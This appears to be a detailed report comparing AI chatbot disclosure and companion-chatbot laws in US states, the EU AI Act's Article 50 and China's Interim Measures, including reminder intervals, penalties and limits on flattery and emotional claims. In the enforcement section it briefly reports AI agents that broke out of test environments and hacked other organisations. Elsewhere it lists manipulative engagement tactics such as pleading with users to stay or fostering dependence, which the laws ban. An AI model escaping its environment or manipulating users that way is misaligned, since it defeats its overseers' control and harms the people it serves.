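California's three-hour reminder for minors may be short-lived. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is good evidence that legislators think the definition covers general assistants.

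The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots will instead have to tell the children, in child-appropriate language and format, that they are dealing with an AI, and reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions". The new law sets no interval for this. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, too little time to reach a three-hour reminder, and only a parent can change those limits.

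The new law also covers companies that avoid learning their users' ages. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

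The timing seems to leave an accidental gap in the first half of 2027, when companies would have no duty to remind minors. The new notices start in July 2027, but the section that deletes the old ones has no start date of its own, and most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. The general "reasonable person" rule would still apply during the gap. Another bill amending the same section, SB 300, was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, and could affect the gap if it became law.

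### How often chatbots must repeat the notice

Other states soon followed New York and California, though published counts are confusing. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted such laws in the first half of 2026, but names only eleven. The eleven include New York and California, whose laws date from 2025, and MultiState lists Hawaii's bill as still waiting for the governor's signature.

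Hawaii's governor later signed the state's bill, bringing the total to twelve laws, ten of them new in 2026. Tobey and colleagues name the same twelve in their September review. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, by Gluck and Fryc (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists all twelve as enacted. It also includes other laws, such as Maine's consumer rule and Utah's law on mental health chatbots.

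Two later laws, California's SB 1119 and an October 2026 New York law restricting what chatbots may do with minors, do not change the total because both states were already on the list. A later version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) still shows Michigan's bill as having passed only one chamber, so the known total in December 2026 is twelve states.

| State and law | Reminder for adults | Reminder for minors | In force |
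|---|---|---|---|
| **New York**, S 3008C | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Since November 2025 |
| **California**, SB 243 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours, until SB 1119 replaces it | Since January 2026 |
| **Hawaii**, SB 3001 | No fixed interval | Every hour | By September 2026 |
| **Colorado**, HB 1263 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | From 2027 |
| **Connecticut**, SB 5 | Every 3 hours | Every hour | From 2027 |
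| **Georgia**, SB 540 | Every 3 hours | Every hour or every 3 hours (trackers disagree) | From 2027 |
| **Idaho**, SB 1297 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours | From 2027 |
| **Iowa**, SF 2417 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | From 2027 |
| **Nebraska**, LB 525 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours | From 2027 |
| **Oregon**, SB 1546 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours, to take a break | From 2027 |
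| **Rhode Island**, SB 2195 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | From 2027 |
| **Washington**, HB 2225 | Every 3 hours | Every hour | From 2027 |

On Georgia, Gluck and Fryc list an hourly reminder for minors, while MultiState puts the state among those with one three-hour rule for everybody.

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve laws require operators to disclose the AI clearly and conspicuously, including those that set no fixed interval for adults. Some require this only at the start of a conversation, and California's rule for adults is subject to its "reasonable person" condition. Most of the laws apply to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which could include systems that are not companions. All the states except Hawaii exempt chatbots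 that serve business purposes or other narrow functions.

Someone who chats for half an hour every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use, even though they use a chatbot enough to qualify for Manoli and colleagues' survey. In states that otherwise require only an opening notice, the reminder adds protection only for people with extremely long sessions. These may be the people most at risk, but dependence can also grow through short daily visits.

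### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered national disclosure rules. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, is best known for its proposed ban on AI companions for minors, but it would also require chatbots to identify themselves as machines to all users, including adults. The original bill required a notice at the start of every conversation and every 30 minutes after that, six times as often as New York's law requires, and barred chatbots from claiming to be human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026 and kept the disclosure to all users.

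The House of Representatives took a milder approach. On 29 June it passed a package of child safety measures by a large majority, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. Gluck and Fryc list among the package's provisions a notice to all users every three hours, which would bring the rules for adults in the rest of the country roughly into line with New York's. A Senate committee advanced four rival proposals in August, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

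## What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The rule covers bank chatbots as well as companion apps, and it applies whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone.

The main duty, in Article 50(1), requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*). Most of the detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission can contest its interpretation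 in court.

The Commission intends the notice to help people make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid overreliance, and calibrate their trust. The notice can achieve the last two aims only if people behave differently once they know they are dealing with AI, and one experiment has tested whether they do, using an Article 50-style notice. Calibration has a further problem, because the notice is the same on a tax chatbot that is nearly always right as on one that is often wrong, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. At most, it can bring someone's trust into line with what they think of AI in general.

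### Which systems and companies the duty covers

The European Commission sets out four conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- It is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies do not count.
- Its provider intends it to interact with people, who can give it input and get a response to that input. A single question and answer is enough, but a spam filter does not interact in this sense.
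- The interaction is direct. If a customer service worker uses an AI tool to help write a reply, the customer is dealing with the worker.
- There is a human being on the other end. Exchanges between two pieces of software fall outside the rule if the output is not meant to reach a person.

ELIZA, which used hand-written templates, would probably not count as AI under the Act and so would not meet the first condition, even though some of Weizenbaum's subjects took it for a human. If a business used a scripted bot like ELIZA today, customers would have to rely on consumer law, which prohibits misleading them about the main characteristics of a service.

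Under the third condition, the Commission exempts a company from the duty only if a human properly reviews the chatbot's messages and sends them as the customer's main contact. Paying someone to glance at the messages and calling that person the sender is not enough, nor is having a human who could step in.

The duty falls on the provider, the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has no duty under Article 50(1). A hotel that rents a ready-made booking chatbot is only a deployer, but a hotel that builds its own is also a provider. Utah and Maine instead put the duty on the business that deals with the consumer.

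Under the EU AI Act, the chatbot's provider should build in the notice that users are dealing with an AI, so a small hotel that uses the chatbot does not have to design one. But the hotel may control the surrounding web page and could hide the notice behind its own branding. The Commission expects providers to keep people informed throughout a system's life, whoever deploys it, but this expectation covers only the system as the provider supplied it.

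The same duty applies to providers of free and open-source systems, and to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Researchers do not have to give the notice if a system is used only for scientific research, since it would otherwise be hard to test whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. Police may use undercover AI agents if a law authorises it, but a chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must identify itself as AI.

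### What counts as adequate notice

Providers can choose how to give the notice, but it must be clear, easy to distinguish from other content, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first interaction. The European Commission adds that the notice must make explicit that the other party is artificial and not human. The Commission's examples include a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system", a chatbot's opening message, and a spoken sentence at the start of a call.

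The Commission also lists notices, some of them common, that are inadequate on their own. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark that only software can read. The word "assistant" is too vague, since people can also be assistants. "Services on this website use AI" does not tell visitors which part of the website is AI. "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) names a technology without explaining what the user is dealing with.

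Distinctive tones can help people recognise an AI, but the Commission does not consider them sufficient by themselves. The same reasoning probably applies to the ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan proposed, because a robotic voice, like a tone, helps only listeners who know what it means. A company using a ring modulator in the EU would be wise to have the system also say that it is an AI.

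In most cases, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough. Point 40 of the guidelines says that reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings. These include:

- companion chatbots and other systems to which users may become attached
- conversations with people in distress or at risk of addiction-like behaviour
- systems that deal with children, elderly people or people with disabilities
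- advice on health, law, insurance or money.

A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. Utah's rule for ordinary businesses generally requires disclosure only when someone asks.

The Commission sets no interval for reminders. It wants notices to fit their context, partly because people stop noticing a banner they see all the time. If someone in Vienna chatted with a companion app all evening, the company would have to give a notice at the start and probably some reminders later. It would have to choose when to give the reminders and might have to defend that choice, whereas New York's law sets the interval. If the character claimed to be a woman typing in Ohio and the user seemed likely to believe it, the system would also have to make clear that it was an AI.

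It is also unclear whether a provider must repeat the notice when someone returns the next day. Point 40 refers to the first interaction with a particular person, which suggests that one notice could be enough indefinitely. But under point 143, a notice should come at the start of "an interactive session", which suggests that each new session needs its own.

A bigger difficulty is that two of the Commission's statements, taken together, would require reminders from ChatGPT and nearly every other public chatbot. The Commission assumes that any system open to the public may deal with children and elderly people, and it lists systems that deal with such people among those likely to need reminders. A single notice would then not be enough in most cases. The Commission probably did not intend this, but it does not say which public chatbots need reminders.

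A provider could also object that Article 50 mentions only the first interaction, so the Commission has added a duty the legislature left out. The Commission's best answer is that the Act requires people to be informed, and someone who no longer believes the opening notice is not meaningfully informed. Until a court decides, the duty to give reminders is less certain for AI companion companies in Europe than for those in New York.

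### Agents that act for someone else

AI agents carry out tasks such as making bookings, answering letters or negotiating contracts, and may contact people who never chose to use AI. In point 31, the European Commission says that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so they should build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. An agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

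Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, so the duty to name the client comes only from the guidelines. A restaurant that takes bookings from agents has good reason to want to know who will turn up, but the duty may also reduce people's privacy. Someone using an agent to ask several clinics the price of a treatment might not want to give a name, and a friend making the same calls would not have to. The Commission does not discuss such cases.

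An agent can name its client without disclosing intent. For example, it can truthfully say it is calling for Mrs Huber without mentioning that she told it to push the price down by a third.

### When is it obvious that a system is AI?

Providers can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. This standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must identify who is likely to encounter the system, including people it was not designed for, and judge what an average member of that audience would notice. The provider must be able to demonstrate that the exception applies.

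The Commission interprets the exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for the average person. It points out that people may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they encounter it.

A system's voice and appearance affect how obvious it is that the system is a machine. Visible machinery makes this more obvious in a robot, while closely imitating a person or animal makes it less so. For a system used on a screen or over the phone, the Commission would consider its writing style, its voice, how far it personalises its answers, and whether its profile picture shows a person.

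Article 50 allows AI systems to resemble humans. A company can give its chatbot a woman's name, photograph and warm voice, as long as it tells people they are talking to an AI. The resemblance only makes it harder for the company to skip the notice.

The Act gives companies little reason to make their systems more machine-like. A company that wants a human-sounding voice only has to add one sentence disclosing the AI. A company that chooses a robotic voice for a public service gains almost nothing, because the Commission says providers cannot rely on the exception for obvious AI if the audience includes vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious. The company would gain more from that choice under Maine's rule.

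The Commission's interpretation is open to challenge. The Act refers to a reasonably observant person, but almost any public audience includes some children and some people with dementia. If their presence always rules out the exception, the test is no longer really about the average person. The Commission can reply that vulnerable people need the notice most and that giving it is a very small burden. These are good reasons for companies to give the notice anyway, but they do not settle what the Act means.

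### Three test cases

A code assistant available only to professional developers is the clearest case for the exception. The European Commission lists it as an example because these users do not expect a human and can easily recognise suggestions from an AI. The exception might not apply if the provider also sold the assistant to schoolchildren. If the assistant became an agent that sent strangers comments about their software, it would have to identify itself to them, because they might not know it was an AI even though the developer using it would.

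According to the Commission, Article 50 requires a notice for a lifelike robotic pet because people might mistake it for a real animal. Providers must therefore do more than make clear that a system is not a person. Visible metal joints would make the pet's nature more obvious, but might make it less comforting to someone who cannot keep a real dog. A notice lets the provider keep the pet lifelike, though a printed label would be of little use to someone with advanced dementia. The Commission requires providers to adapt notices to such users, but does not explain how to inform someone who cannot retain the information.

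A phone agent that calls a hair salon in a natural voice, as Google Duplex did in 2018, clearly has to identify itself. An agent with a flat, robotic voice probably does too, because the provider cannot know who will answer the phone. Duplex's later introduction, "I'm Google's automated booking service", may not be sufficient notice now. "Automated" suggests a machine but does not mention AI, and the introduction does not name the customer. "I'm an AI calling for Anna Huber" would meet both of the Commission's requirements, and the system could still use human speech fillers such as "um" after saying it.

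### Marked content, emotion recognition and deepfakes

Article 50 contains three other duties, which mostly concern what AI produces or detects rather than conversations with it.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50(1)** | Providers of interactive AI | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **50(2)** | Providers of AI that generates content | Add marks that software can read and make the content detectable as AI-made | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
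| **50(3)** | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **50(4)** | Deployers who publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts | Disclose that AI made or altered them | Since 2 August 2026 |

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, but not small edits such as spelling corrections. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, helps companies comply with this duty and the duty to label deepfakes. Companies that sign the code agree to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European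 Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. There is no such code for Article 50(1), so each provider must decide what a good notice looks like.

The duty on emotion recognition applies to systems that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a recording of the face. A call centre whose software infers callers' moods from their voices would probably have to tell them. The duty probably does not cover a chatbot that infers from a user's typed words that they are sad, because those words are unlikely to count as biometric data. Article 50 has no specific rule for systems that express feelings of their own.

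Deepfakes are AI-made images, sounds or videos that falsely appear authentic. The European Commission counts realistic human figures who could plausibly exist as well as copies of real people, so a company that uses a lifelike invented presenter in a video may have to label the video. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, the company can give the notice in a way that does not spoil the work. The duty to label text covers only texts that inform the public about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

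### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some practices even when users know they are dealing with AI. Among other practices, it bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that the Act's first bans began to apply in February 2025, eighteen months before Article 50.

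A company cannot avoid these bans by labelling its system. The European Commission notes that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful under the rest of the Act. A sales chatbot that is labelled as AI and pleads with a lonely customer to stay would satisfy Article 50(1) but could still break Article 5.

A breach of Article 5 would be much harder to prove, however. Under the first ban, a regulator must show that the system used a prohibited technique, that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also have caused significant harm, or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm would probably be too small if the chatbot sold the customer one more month at ten euros, but the case would be much stronger if it talked the customer out of their savings. The ban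 on exploiting vulnerabilities has the same harm requirement, and loneliness alone may not count as the kind of social situation the Act covers.

Article 5 targets manipulation and does not restrict AI systems' use of faces or pronouns, an approach that critics of Claypool's proposals would prefer. By contrast, an authority can show that a provider broke Article 50(1) without proving that anyone suffered harm. It only has to find that a notice was missing or inadequate and that it was not obvious that people were interacting with an AI.

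### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. For breaches of Article 5, the maximum for large companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. According to JURIST, national authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

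Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority that oversees the system, even if they have never used it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model normally answers to a national authority, and EU institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

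According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, on 17 June 2026 nine member states had designated both kinds of national authority that the Act requires, twelve had done so only in part or were still planning to, and six had designated none. The law firm CMS reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that every country has complied, and that the EU's initial list contains about 2,000 authorities. The two accounts can both be true only if the list came later. A long list of authorities does not show that any of them has staff working on chatbots. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

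By early December 2026, no fine or formal case under Article 50 had become public. The Commission's best-known inquiries under the Act concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about these agents in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

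Four months is a short time to bring a case, so the lack of one does not show that companies are complying. The AI Office may also settle problems privately. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" for the rules on the most advanced models in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the AI Office handles chatbot notices the same way, it could persuade a company to reword an unclear notice without the public hearing of a dispute.

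## Which laws restrict human-like behaviour itself?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act allows a chatbot to tell users that it loves them, once they have been told it is an AI. Newer laws in New York, Washington State, California and China limit what a chatbot may say or do after that notice. The American limits mostly protect minors, while several of the Chinese ones also protect adults. None of these laws requires chatbots to sound robotic or prohibits giving them a human face.

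### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the strictest of the American laws on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), names twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. Nine of them concern posing as a person, claiming feelings or building attachment. A chatbot has an unsafe feature if it does any of these things:

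- suggests that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents what it says as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal
- flatters the user
- asks about the user's emotions, or brings them up, beyond directly answering a prompt
- uses information about the user's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
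- deceives minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature"
- encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help
- has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general has named that feature in a regulation.

The other three cover sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or drug use, and putting engagement ahead of safety.

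New York's 2025 law on AI companions applies to systems that simulate a relationship. The new law covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, so it clearly includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts bots for customer service, research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a company's internal tools.

The law also affects adults, because an operator may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Stating one's age is not enough, so an adult who refuses the age check will get the same restricted chatbot as a child. At least one of the methods must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information after the check.

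The attorney general can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Destroying an algorithm could cost a large company far more than the fines. Families cannot sue under the law. The version introduced in January, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let injured people sue. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

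The legislature also dropped a ban on chatbots using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. That ban would have put into law, for minors, one of the restrictions that Claypool proposed for Public Citizen. Dropping it makes compliance much easier, because a chatbot can still say "I can't open that file". But the ban on flattery became broader, because the original bill banned it only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and the final law removed that condition.

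### How far does New York's law reach?

Read literally, the law forbids some harmless conversations. A chatbot that plays Juliet for a sixteen-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* is presenting itself as a fictional human character. It could probably write a scene for Juliet, because it would not be claiming to be her. A chatbot that introduces itself as the student's maths tutor may be implying a professional relationship, and one that says "I prefer your second opening" sounds like it is giving a personal opinion.

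Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum made this criticism to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, saying it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this. Until then, cautious companies will probably remove more than the legislature intended.

The Business Council of New York State objected more strongly while the bill was pending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Council's 9 May memo, which warned that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The final law does not ban minors from chatbots. But its definition of an unsafe feature covers outputs "at any point" in an interaction, with no general allowance for a company that took reasonable care. Language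 models' output is not fully predictable, so companies that cannot rule out an occasional compliment might find it safer to keep minors off some products, as the Council warned.

The wording on sentience raises a different problem, because referring to the "non-sentient nature" of AI companions treats a disputed question as settled. If a fifteen-year-old in New York asks a chatbot whether it is conscious and it answers that nobody knows, as Schwitzgebel and Sebo would want, the attorney general could argue that the answer deceives the child. Nobody would have to show that this child was misled, because an output can be deceptive under the law if it has a "tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. The law does not force the chatbot to deny being conscious, however, since the chatbot could decline to discuss the subject.

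### Washington's ban on claiming to be human

Washington's HB 2225 became law on 24 March 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225*, and takes effect on the same day as New York's. It is unusual among the American laws because one of its limits on behaviour protects adults as well as minors.

The House's version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. The same duty covers any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice that the chatbot is artificial. If a chatbot told an adult user that it was a woman typing in Ohio, the operator could not rely on the notice as a defence and would have to show that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent such claims.

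The text does not mention role-play. An adult who asks an AI companion to play a ship's captain will get sentences that conflict with the notice if taken literally. The operator could argue that it was reasonable not to block them because the user set up the fiction. The operator would find it harder to defend a character that claims to be human without being asked.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors, it must also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The House text gives eight examples:

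- prompting the user to return for emotional support or company
- praising the user excessively in order to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for support
- encouraging minors to hide things from parents or other trusted adults
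- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to come back often
- asking for gifts or purchases as a way to keep the relationship going.

These examples describe ways of keeping a user attached, and most would be objectionable from a human too. In this respect, Washington's list is narrower than New York's. A chatbot in Washington may tell a fourteen-year-old that it enjoyed their poem, provided it does not use the compliment to keep them attached, whereas in New York the claim to have enjoyed the poem would itself be a problem.

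Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the same core duties in the enacted law and reports that private individuals can sue. A breach also counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that Oregon's 2026 law also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, and warns that complying with California's SB 243 will not satisfy either state's law.

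### California's limits on claims to children

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children under eighteen must take reasonable measures to prevent their companion chatbots from "claiming that the companion chatbot is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". The law's other limits on how a chatbot presents itself to a child, in the text at GovBuddy, forbid:

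- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving praise out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or asking for money to maintain the relationship.

California's wording avoids New York's difficulty over sentience, because a chatbot that says nobody knows whether AI can be conscious has not claimed to be conscious. A chatbot can also still respond kindly to a child by saying "That sounds disappointing" instead of "I'm sad that you failed your exam", which looks like a claim to have emotions.

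California and New York also treat memory differently. By default, chatbots in California must not build on a child's earlier conversations, but a parent can switch this feature on. Operators may offer it by default to users of sixteen and seventeen if they have effective safeguards. New York bars the use of older personal information with any minor, even if a parent wants the chatbot to remember, for example, that a child has an eating disorder so that it avoids suggesting diets.

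In California, a parent can turn on a chatbot's memory for a twelve-year-old but cannot waive the ban on the chatbot claiming to have feelings, such as love for the child.

### What survived of Tennessee's felony bill

Tennessee's legislature considered a much harsher bill. As introduced in January 2026, SB 1493 would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to knowingly train AI to behave in certain ways. These included plainly dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging suicide or murder, and normal functions of a companion chatbot, such as providing emotional support through open-ended conversation.

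PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* quotes another provision of the bill, which covered training AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". This could have made it a crime to build an ordinary voice assistant, even one that said it was an AI. The provision came closer than any of the enacted laws to banning human-like voices and faces.

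None of these crimes became law. Legislators turned the bill into a request for a study of AI and child safety, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body. The commission expects to consider the final report in January 2027. LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026) can mislead readers because it marks the bill as enacted above a summary of the original felonies.

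Tennessee did pass a narrow rule about presentation in the same session. Public Chapter 647 prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI can still break this rule, for example by calling itself a qualified AI therapist. Because the rule concerns false claims of competence, it addresses overtrust more than the mistaken belief that a human is speaking.

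### China's rules on emotional interaction

China regulates companion chatbots as a category of service. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports that five government departments, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

Article 2 of China's rules (translated in full into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) covers services that imitate a natural person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in China. This includes care, company and support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the rules unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

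Article 6 encourages providers of human-like companions to expand into childcare and company for the elderly. The government wants to shape the industry rather than eliminate it, and many of the limits protect users of every age.

Article 8 bans catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also bans psychologically manipulating people into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this provision does not require the harm to be significant. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent.

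Minors may not have virtual relatives or virtual partners. Children under fourteen need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to block particular characters.

Providers must tell all users that they are dealing with AI and not a natural person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also give a reminder about the time spent, rather than about the user talking to AI. If someone in Shanghai chatted with an AI companion from 6:00 to 11:30 p.m., the app would have to give this reminder shortly after 8 and again after 10.

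Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence that applies to any continuous use. The broader reading seems more likely because a company can count hours much more easily than it can diagnose dependence.

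When a user asks to stop, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must also end the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. This protects adults in China from chatbots that plead with users to stay, which Washington's list does only for minors.

Regulators usually begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem, unless another law sets a penalty. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. These fines are trivial for a large company, so a shutdown is the more serious penalty. App stores must also check a service's safety assessment and can refuse to list the service.

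### How the Chinese rules narrowed after the draft

The draft of 27 December 2025 had a wider scope. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), Article 2 covered products and services that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. It did not require the interaction to be continuous and listed no excluded services. The draft might have covered a shop's chatbot with a name and a cheerful personality if it comforted a customer over a lost parcel.

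In *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), Mayer Brown interpreted the draft as covering personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions. The final version removes most of the uncertainty about what the rules cover for shops and employers. Some remains for general assistants, because a person may use the same system for both spreadsheets and comfort.

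The article on the state's general approach also changed. The draft referred to preventing abuse and loss of control, while the final text refers to encouraging services to improve and do good. This change probably matters less in practice than the narrower scope.

Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions are still too loose, that the rules leave it unclear which companies bear the duties, and that they rely on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. Dong and Wang would take users' mental condition into account. A depressed thirty-year-old may be in more danger from a virtual partner than a contented seventeen-year-old, yet the rules bar only the seventeen-year-old from having one. However, the proposal would require providers to find out about users' mental health, which creates a serious privacy risk.

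### Design, output and effect

The laws use different tests for a breach. An output test depends on what the chatbot said, so an investigator can often apply it by reading a transcript. A design test depends on what the company built or aimed to achieve, and an effect test depends on what happened to the user.

| Law | Who is protected | Behaviour limited | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York**, S 9051-B | Minors, and adults who have not passed an age check | Posing as human or alive; claiming emotions, opinions or a relationship; flattery; unprompted emotional questions; personal memory | Output, with a design test for memory |
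| **Washington**, HB 2225 | Everyone | Claiming to be human or contradicting the notice | Output, if the operator failed to take reasonable measures |
| **Washington**, HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Romance, pleading, excessive praise and other ways of prolonging attachment | Output and design, with the same allowance |
| **California**, SB 1119 | Children, and everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; romance; encouraging emotional reliance | Output, if the operator failed to take reasonable measures |
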